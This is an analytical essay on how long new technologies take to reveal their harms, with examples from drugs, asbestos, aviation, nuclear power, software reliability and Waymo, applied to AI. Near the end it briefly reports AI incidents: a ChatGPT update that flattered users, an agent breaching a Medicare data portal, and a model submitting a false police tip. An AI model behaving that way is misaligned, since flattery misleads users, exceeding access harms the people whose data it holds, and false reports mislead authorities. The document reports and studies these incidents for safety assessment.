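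These statistics leave out much of the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. The economist Chad Syverson argues in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) that this omission is too small to explain the slowdown. The output lost after 2004 far exceeded published estimates of what those services were worth to Americans. Productivity also slowed in many other countries, and the size of each country's slowdown had little to do with how much it used information technology.

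Gordon's account of the past is better supported than his predictions about the future. A forecaster in 1900 who extended the growth trend, before factories had reorganised around electric motors, would have missed the fastest growth in American history. Kurzweil mistakenly treated faster computation as a measure of progress in general.

### Tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what would have to happen for rapid progress in computing to speed up the whole economy. Suppose output depends on information, which is growing fast, and on everything else, which is growing slowly:

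output growth = s × growth of information + (1 - s) × growth of everything else

The share s is the fraction of spending that goes to information. If information grows by 30% a year and has a share of 5%, it adds 1.5 percentage points to growth. Whether growth accelerates over time depends on how easily people can substitute information for other things. If they can do so easily, s rises as information gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If they can't, s falls, and the slow-growing parts of the economy hold back the rest. For example, cheaper computation adds little to growth if people mainly want more housing or more time with a nurse.

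Nordhaus looked for several signs of acceleration in American data, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Most were absent. Capital's share had risen, but so slowly that a take-off would still have been many decades away. His data end before generative AI, which can do many tasks that earlier computers could not and may therefore be easier to substitute for human labour.

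AI's effect on productivity so far is probably too small to stand out. In August 2026, American workers used generative AI for 5.3% of their working hours. If it made them a third more productive during those hours, it would raise output per hour across the economy by about 1.8%. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that is about half a percentage point a year. That would offset less than half of the slowdown that Gordon found after 1970, and American productivity growth often changes by more than half a point from year to year.

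## How long harms took to be noticed after a product went on sale

The harms of a new product can be as slow to appear as its economic benefits. When a new drug turns out to have a safety problem, American regulators typically issue their first warning about four years after approving it. Scientists took about seventy years to prove that machine-made cigarettes cause lung cancer. People have noticed harms soonest when the injury quickly followed use and rarely had any other cause. Generative AI has been in mass use for only four years, so people have had time to notice its immediate harms but not any that take a decade to develop.

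### The parts of the delay

The first part of the delay is latency, the time from exposure to a product until the injury appears. It ranges from minutes for an allergic reaction to about forty years for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. If the injury is rare, many people also have to use the product before anyone suffers it.

Someone then has to collect the cases, and researchers have to prove that the product caused the harm, often by comparing users with similar people who did not use it. Finally, companies, regulators and the public have to accept the proof.

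Even in medicine, which has official systems for reporting side effects, most cases go unreported. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that less than 10% of adverse drug reactions are reported to the voluntary system run by the FDA, the American drug regulator.

### The rule of three

A simple calculation shows how many users it takes for a rare harm to appear. If a harm strikes one user in N, the chance that none of n users suffers it is

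(1 - 1/N)^n ≈ exp(-n/N)

If a harm affects one in N people, a study must observe about 3N people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug will probably detect a harm that affects one user in 1,000. It has only a 26% chance of detecting one that affects one user in 10,000, even though such a harm would injure about 100 people if a million took the drug. Most trials that the FDA relies on for approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A six-month trial cannot detect an injury that takes a year to develop, however many patients it enrols.

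A single case also rarely raises suspicion if the injury is already common. Suppose a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 2%. Researchers would need to follow about 2,400 users and 2,400 non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the drug instead gave one user in a hundred a disease that almost nobody else gets, there would probably be at least one case among 300 users, and a few cases would stand out.

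### Safety problems found after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 32% of the drugs had at least one safety withdrawal, new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) or public safety announcement. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so most of the affected drugs stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

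Lasser and colleagues counted only boxed warnings and withdrawals among 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, about 10% of the drugs had received a boxed warning or been withdrawn, but many had not been on sale for long. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years. Half of these warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of launch.

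Half of the withdrawals came within two years of the drug going on sale, but even a quick withdrawal can come after many people have taken the drug. Nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998, three of which had been on sale for less than two years.

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied medicines withdrawn anywhere in the world, mostly between 1953 and 2013. They looked up the dates of each medicine's launch, the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal. The table shows the median delays between these dates, which do not add up because the median of a total is generally not the sum of the medians of its parts.

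| Period | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The delays were shorter for newer drugs, partly because a study that ended in 2014 could not record a delay of more than 14 years for a drug launched in 2000. Better reporting probably helped too. But when a reaction was first reported sooner, the time from that report to the withdrawal was no shorter. In 71% of cases, individual case reports were the best evidence available before the withdrawal, so regulators often had to act without a formal study or wait for one.

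Faster approval may leave more problems to find later. A 1992 law gave the FDA money to speed up its reviews. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the law later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Closer monitoring of drugs already on sale could also explain some of the increase.

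### Thalidomide, diethylstilbestrol and Vioxx

The next table gives dates for seven harmful products. The dates for convincing evidence are approximate, because experts rarely change their minds all at once.

| Product | On sale | Early warning | Convincing evidence | Years on sale by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1960 (nerve damage) | 1961 | 4 |
| Vioxx | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | 5 |
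| Diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy | 1947 | 1938 (cancer in mice) | 1971 | 24 |
| Asbestos (lung scarring) | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | 51 |
| Asbestos (mesothelioma) | 1879 | 1940s | 1964 | 85 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1979 | 56 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | 57 |
| Machine-made cigarettes | 1880s | 1912 | 1954 | About 70 |

The German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It damages an embryo if the mother takes it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). The injuries were visible at birth, about eight months later, but doctors took four years to identify the cause. They did not connect early cases with the drug or denied that it was to blame, and most of the delay came from failing to collect the cases and look for a common cause. By the time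 most countries withdrew thalidomide in 1961 and 1962, it had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

An earlier warning about a different harm helped protect Americans. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that the doctor Leslie Florence wrote to the British Medical Journal about patients whose feet and hands went numb after months on thalidomide. Reports of nerve damage were one reason Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug.

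Almost all of the delay in noticing the harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) was the time the cancer took to develop. American doctors gave this synthetic hormone to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of their daughters developed cancer as teenagers or young adults. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women in Boston with a vaginal cancer that doctors almost never saw at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, while none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. The cancer was so rare that eight patients were enough to reveal the link. Later that year, the FDA warned doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

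The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common among older people anyway. In 2000, a trial of 8,076 arthritis patients found about five times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that the researchers could suggest naproxen protected the heart, because nobody in the trial took a placebo. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial recorded 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking Vioxx and 26 among those taking a placebo.

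More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that the drug may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. This estimate is probably too high because it applies the second trial's risk to every user, and many people took Vioxx for much less time than the patients in that trial.

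Routine health records could have revealed the heart attack risk of Vioxx earlier. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* looked back at European records and found that by the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were about 4.5 times as common as expected among people taking the drug. But the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to check. A system that checked every drug against every illness would also have produced many false alarms.

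### Asbestos, cigarettes, leaded petrol and CFCs

People noticed the harm from asbestos long before they measured it. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust injured workers' lungs. A year later, a London doctor saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the claim.

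Britain did not study the health of asbestos workers systematically until the late 1920s. Two government inspectors examined 363 workers and reported in 1930 that 66% of those employed for 20 years or more had scarred lungs, compared with none of those employed for less than four years. The true share was probably higher, because people too ill to work had already left.

Asbestos cancers took even longer to appear. Lung cancer typically developed 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma about 40 years after. By the time these cancers appeared, factories had reduced the dust. Few people had worked in the cleaner conditions long enough to develop cancer, so nobody could say whether those conditions were safe. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna". It can arise whenever a product changes faster than its harm develops.

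Lung cancer was rare before companies began to mass-produce cigarettes in the 1880s. In 1912, the doctor Isaac Adler suggested that smoking might explain why it was becoming more common, according to *Maintaining momentum*. Others blamed better diagnosis or car exhaust. Two German studies, in 1939 and 1943, found that most lung cancer patients smoked. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-speaking scientists seldom cited them until much later. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their British study in 1950, and by 1954 scientists considered the link proven. Counting from the 1880s overstates the delay for most smokers, because cigarettes became popular only gradually.

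Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. In 1922, the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. The immediate harms were obvious soon after production began. By 1925, nearly two years later, about a dozen workers who made the additive had died, and newspapers had reported that others were hallucinating.

The slow harm that leaded petrol did to children's brains was much harder to prove. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee write that for several decades almost all research on leaded petrol came from the industry or scientists it paid. Independent scientists began to challenge the industry's claims in the 1960s. In 1979, Needleman and other researchers reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, despite having no obvious symptoms.

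CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, did not poison the people who used them, so counting patients could not have revealed the harm. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and research flights in 1987 showed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible.

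These histories cannot show how often early warnings are right, because historians mostly study warnings that turned out to be true. The agency tried to correct for this in its second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), by examining about 80 alleged false alarms.

### Delayed harm in fast-spreading products

Two hypothetical products in a country of 100 million people illustrate the effect of fast adoption. The first gains 12.5 million users a year and levels off after four years, at half the population. The second gains 2 million a year and takes 25 years to reach the same level. Both harm one user in 100,000.

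By the rule of three, a first case becomes likely once 300,000 people have used the product for long enough to develop the injury. If v is the number of new users a year and L is the latency in years, the time until then is

L + 3N/v

The number of people exposed by then is

3N + vL

or the product's maximum number of users, if that is smaller. The table compares a harm that appears at once with one that takes five years.

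| Latency | Result | Half the population in 4 years | Half the population in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Time until a case is likely | 9 days | 8 weeks |
| None | People exposed by then | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Five years | Time until a case is likely | 5 years and 9 days | 5 years and 8 weeks |
| Five years | People exposed by then | 50 million | 10.3 million |

Fast adoption reveals an immediate harm sooner without exposing more people. But if the harm takes five years to appear, fast adoption reveals it only a few weeks sooner and exposes about five times as many people. If one in 100,000 users is injured, about 500 people would eventually suffer the delayed harm from the product that spread quickly and about 100 from the one that spread slowly, even if sales stopped when the first case appeared.

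The gap is wider if adoption follows a logistic curve. If both products start at 1% of the population at launch and approach 100%, the fast one would have 76 million users after five years and the slow one 2.5 million.

AI has spread quickly, and most working-age Americans started using it within four years. If it causes an injury that takes five years to develop, ChatGPT's first users will not show signs of it until late 2027.

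### Evidence of harm from AI

People have noticed some of AI's immediate harms within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests had missed the problem, but users complained so quickly that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

Harm from AI agents can take longer to be noticed because the user may not see what the agent does. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune,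 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Both incidents were real, though they seem to have caused little direct damage. The harm appeared almost immediately in each case, so the delay came from detecting and disclosing it. By comparison, American drug companies have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA. A delay of two or three months is about as long as OpenAI and Anthropic typically take to replace their top models, so the warning may concern a model that is no longer the newest.

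Psychological harm is harder to identify. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their chats and that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many people have such crises without using a chatbot, so these figures don't measure harm from ChatGPT. As with Vioxx and heart attacks, researchers need a comparison group to tell how many cases the product causes. Plaintiffs in lawsuits have blamed chatbots for several suicides, but their claims are not proof of cause.

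The evidence on emotional dependence is a little stronger. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Four weeks is also too short to show the effects of years of use.

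Using AI may make doctors less skilled at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The patients were different in the two periods and the doctors' workload may have changed, so AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

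A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that AI can interfere with learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to work with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The test measured how well they learned a new skill, so it does not show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

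If the Polish doctors did become less skilled, the worst consequences would take much longer to appear. A precancerous growth in the bowel often takes ten years or more to become cancer. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021, so most cancers from growths that doctors missed would not appear until the 2030s.

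## How operating experience makes technologies safer, and why it needs stable designs

Aviation has been better than almost any other industry at fixing its products after they cause harm. Early jets had about 2.5 fatal accidents per million flights, and the newest generation has 0.04. Aircraft types stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of similar aircraft. AI companies replace their top models within months, so few versions build up a long record, and the case for trusting a new one rests partly on the records of its predecessors. Waymo's driverless taxis show that relying on earlier versions' records can work if the software changes but the task stays the same, whereas with general-purpose AI models the tasks change too.

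### From one crash to the whole fleet

In March 1991, a Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. Its flight recorder stored only five measurements, and American investigators could not establish the cause. In September 1994, another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in much the same way, killing 132.

The best evidence came from a 737 that rolled sharply on its way to Richmond, Virginia, in June 1996. The pilots regained control and landed safely, so investigators could now question a crew and test the aircraft. They found that a valve in the rudder's control unit could jam and make the rudder move the opposite way to the pilot's command.

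The investigators published their conclusion in 1999. In 2002, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an airworthiness directive that legally required airlines to fit a new rudder control system within six years. Boeing also fitted it to new 737s. The process took 17 years from the first crash, but it still protected passengers because thousands of 737s were flying when it ended.

Aviation has made each of these steps routine. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and the FAA usually waives penalties for people who report unintentional violations. Investigators publish their findings, regulators order repairs, and manufacturers use the lessons in their next design. A delay at any step means planes fly with the fault for longer. IATA, the airlines' trade association, worries that late investigations are holding back safety improvements,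 according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

The table shows fatal accident rates from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which divides jets into four generations. Each rate is a ten-year average.

| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
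| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and simple autopilots | 2.45 | 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots | 1.11 | 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, better navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

Some of these advances targeted particular kinds of accident. Pilots sometimes flew working aircraft into mountains they could not see, but these crashes were 87% rarer in generation 3 than in generation 2. Fatal losses of control were 91% rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3. Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, so the drop in fatal losses of control is unlikely to be luck.

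Training, air traffic control and airline management also improved, so better aircraft explain only part of the improvement. The gap between the two latest generations may also partly reflect who flies them. Two of the three fatal accidents counted in 2025 involved older cargo jets. The count comes from Airbus, whose own aircraft make most of the generation 4 flights. Airbus left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including it would raise that year's fatal accident rate for all jets from 0.09 to 0.11 per million flights.

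### The 737 MAX

In 2017, the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the certificate it had issued for the original 737 half a century earlier. Boeing therefore mainly had to show that the changes were safe. This approach makes sense for parts that stay the same, but a new part can affect how the old ones behave.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s and pilots would need little retraining. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but still assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter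 a fault.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor led to the crash of a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia, which killed 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the sensor failed again. FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

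The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights, while generation 3 as a whole now has about one fatal crash per seven million flights. The long record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the parts they shared with the MAX, but it provided no evidence about MCAS, which they did not have.

### Lessons from nuclear power

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to turn off the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could expose the core at another plant. The company had not passed the warning on to its customers by March 1979, when almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About half of that reactor's core melted.

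Later that year, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect plants and share reports of faults. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by 2000.

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. Designers of new reactors aim for fewer than one per 100,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, today's 440 or so reactors would have to run for almost 700 years without such an accident to demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence from experience alone.

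A standard design makes it easier to share lessons, but it also spreads faults. The French power company EDF built its reactors in a few standard series. In late 2021 it found cracks in the pipes of one plant, and the following year it had about a dozen reactors shut for checks and repairs. French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years. All copies of an AI model also share the same faults, and far more people may be using the model when someone finds a fault.

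### How much failure-free operation proves

If a system fails at a constant rate, the rule of three also applies to running time. After n hours with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the hourly rate is below

3/n

If there has been one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why operating experience is too slow a way to demonstrate that the most critical systems are safe enough. Aviation rules called for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although the limit did not cover software faults. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the target is not excessive. But demonstrating it would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

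Their rule of thumb is that a system that has run for x hours without failing has an even chance of running for another x. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of surviving another t hours is

x / (x + t)

A 99% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours therefore requires 99,000 hours without a failure.

Finding and fixing faults makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software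 for a long time afterwards.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. This would make failures extremely rare if the versions failed independently, but testing for independence at such low failure rates is just as impractical.

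The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

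Companies cannot do this much driving before launch, so they need other evidence as well. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Simulated miles are useful only as far as the simulated hazards match the real ones.

### What "proven in use" requires

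Engineers sometimes argue that a product is safe because it has already worked safely for years. Safety standards call this a "proven in use" argument. It is valid only if the product and the way people use it stay essentially the same, users notice and report failures, and the record is long enough to support the claim.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) points out that the usual statistical methods discard the old record after any change to the system or its use. This strict rule prevents old flights from being used as evidence about new software, but it also means that a company that keeps improving its product must start its safety record again after each change.

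Suppose a bank uses an AI model to approve payments. The model handles 10 million payments in six months without a serious error, and then its developer replaces it. The next two models do equally well. The table shows what the bank can conclude about the fourth model, with 95% confidence.

| Credit for the three earlier models | Error rate on the fourth model's first day | Error rate after 10 million error-free payments |
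|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | Below 1 in 3.3 million |
| Full | Below 1 in 10 million | Below 1 in 13 million |

If the bank requires fewer than one serious error in 10 million payments, a model needs 30 million error-free payments, or 18 months, to qualify on its own record. Giving no credit for earlier models' records is too strict if the bank replaces its model every six months, because no model would ever qualify, even after ten years without an error. Full credit would be too lenient, since it treats four different models as one.

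### Partial credit for earlier versions

Bayesian methods offer a middle course. An assessor first states how likely different failure rates seem, then updates those beliefs as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Wright applied this approach in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (1995) to a case much like the bank's, in which three products had each handled 10 million demands without a failure.

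They called products similar if an assessor had no reason to expect one to be more reliable than another before seeing them in use. The products could still have different failure rates, but these had to come from the same unknown distribution. The assessor is therefore unsure both how reliable each earlier product was and how much products of this kind vary. A longer record helps the assessor estimate each product's reliability, but the assessor can learn how much the products vary only by observing more of them.

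Based on its three predecessors, an untested fourth product had about a 75% chance of handling 10 million demands without failure. A product with no predecessors that had already handled 10 million demands without failure had a 94% to 96% chance of handling another 10 million. With both kinds of evidence, the chance was 98% to 99%. These figures are for assessors who initially gave the product no more than a 10% chance.

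Littlewood and Wright suspected that k perfect predecessors might give the next product a chance of k/(k + 1). If so, roughly 15 to 23 perfect predecessors would give as much confidence as a product's own record. With a new model every six months, that would take about 7 to 12 years.

The 94% to 96% range is far higher than the even chance that Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb gives for the same record. Littlewood and Wright's assessors started out believing that some products might be almost faultless, and a product that has survived 10 million demands is probably one of them. Assessors can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same record, depending on what they believed at the start.

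An assessor can give more credit if there is good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which the old version has an unlimited failure-free record. The lowest confidence that the new version's failure rate is no more than p is then approximately

φ exp(-en) / (φ exp(-en) + (1 - φ) exp(-pn))

Here n is the number of times people have used the new version without a failure, φ is the probability that the change made nothing worse, and e is a stricter failure rate that the assessor already had some reason to think both versions met.

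Suppose φ is 95%, p is one in a million and e is one in ten million. Confidence in the new version is then 95% on its first day, 97.9% after a million failure-free uses and 99.6% after three million. Without credit for the old version's record, reaching 95% would take about three million failure-free uses. But confidence on the first day cannot exceed φ, however good the old record is.

The formula requires φ to hold no matter how safe the old version turns out to be. Adding an independent monitor that can only block dangerous actions comes close to meeting this condition, because the new system should fail only where the old one would have. Retraining an AI model doesn't guarantee this, because it can change any of the model's answers. An updated model can pass its developer's tests and still be worse than the previous one, as happened in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter its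 users.

If the assessor knows only that new versions are usually at least as safe as old ones, more evidence that the old version is safe can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. This is because a replacement is likely to fall short of an almost perfect version.

Some regulators already give credit for similarity. The FDA simplifies approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French law requires changes to railways to leave them at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that such claims can make assessors too optimistic. Even if the new system is certainly no worse, an assessor who starts with the old system's range of likely failure rates may overestimate the new one's reliability, because the improvement could have turned faults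 that tests would catch quickly into rarer faults that tests miss.

### Software with millions of users

Software companies can gain operating experience and fix faults faster than aircraft makers. In July 2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, so a new version could handle three billion in under 30 hours. If none of them led to a certain kind of failure, the developer could be 95% confident that such failures affected fewer than one message in a billion. The developer can also keep logs and correct the model for everyone at once, while airlines needed years to replace the 737's rudder controls.

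This works well for failures that somebody recognises at once, but not for harms that take years to appear. Even an immediate failure can go unnoticed, because a log normally records what the software did, not whether it was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can stop a driverless car from making a planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the log doesn't record whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

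Salako and Muhammad also show that missing details in a log can mislead an assessor. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes, braking twice without need and twice failing to brake when it should have. If the log records the four mistakes but not their type, an assessor can't be sure how often the monitor misses a real danger. Even an assessor who tries to allow for this uncertainty can end up dangerously overconfident.

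### Waymo's record

Driverless cars are a good test of whether a safety record can survive frequent software changes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table compares its latest results with two earlier sets.

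| Driverless miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | Crashes with an airbag deployed | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The results hardly changed as the distance grew by 60%, although Waymo kept releasing new software. The company combines the miles from all its releases because each one alone would have too little data. Newer releases still strongly affect the combined results, since Waymo has driven most of its miles recently.

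The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. A reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, means Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Assuming the current human crash rate, the earlier percentages also correspond to about three crashes each. The rise from 92% to 95% would then come from Waymo driving more miles without another serious crash, which doesn't prove that the newer software is safer. Some police reports also arrive too late for Waymo to include.

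Combining data from several releases could hide one bad release. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 11 in four weeks. A release that doubled this rate would raise that to about 21, enough to notice within a month. But serious crashes happen only once per 90 million miles, or about once every five months, so it could take several years to notice that a release had doubled their rate.

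Waymo therefore evaluates each software release before putting it on the road, partly by testing how it handles dangerous situations, rather than relying on the combined crash record to approve it. It uses that record to check whether the evaluation process works. The record is evidence about how Waymo develops and tests software, and it supports the safety of the newest release as long as Waymo keeps applying the same standards.

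Waymo has a strong financial interest in the results, but it publishes the underlying data, and federal rules require it to report crashes. The comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The company says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Its total is just short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes.

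A fleet-wide update does not always fix a problem immediately, either. In November 2025, Waymo updated its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, but the school district reported at least five more cases afterwards. Nobody was hurt, so the fault could not have shown up in injury figures.

Even so, Waymo's record is the best evidence that frequently updated software can build up useful operating experience. Old records can stay useful after the software changes because the cars still have to take people through city streets without hitting anything, and a collision is still easy to recognise.

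### When the task changes too

General-purpose AI models have no standard unit of use like the mile for cars. One message to a chatbot may ask for a recipe, while another may start an agent that works for hours and can spend money. A billion safely handled recipe requests are poor evidence that such an agent is safe. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that engineers had no good way to predict it for another.

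As models become able to complete longer tasks, people give them longer jobs, in which a mistake can do more damage before anyone notices. A new model may cause more harm than its predecessor, even if it is safer at every old task, because people trust it with riskier work.

Comparisons with people are also harder. Police reports show how often human drivers crash, but nobody keeps a similar record of how often people give bad medical advice or damage a database. Waymo must report any crash that injures someone, while a chatbot user may never find out that an answer was bad.

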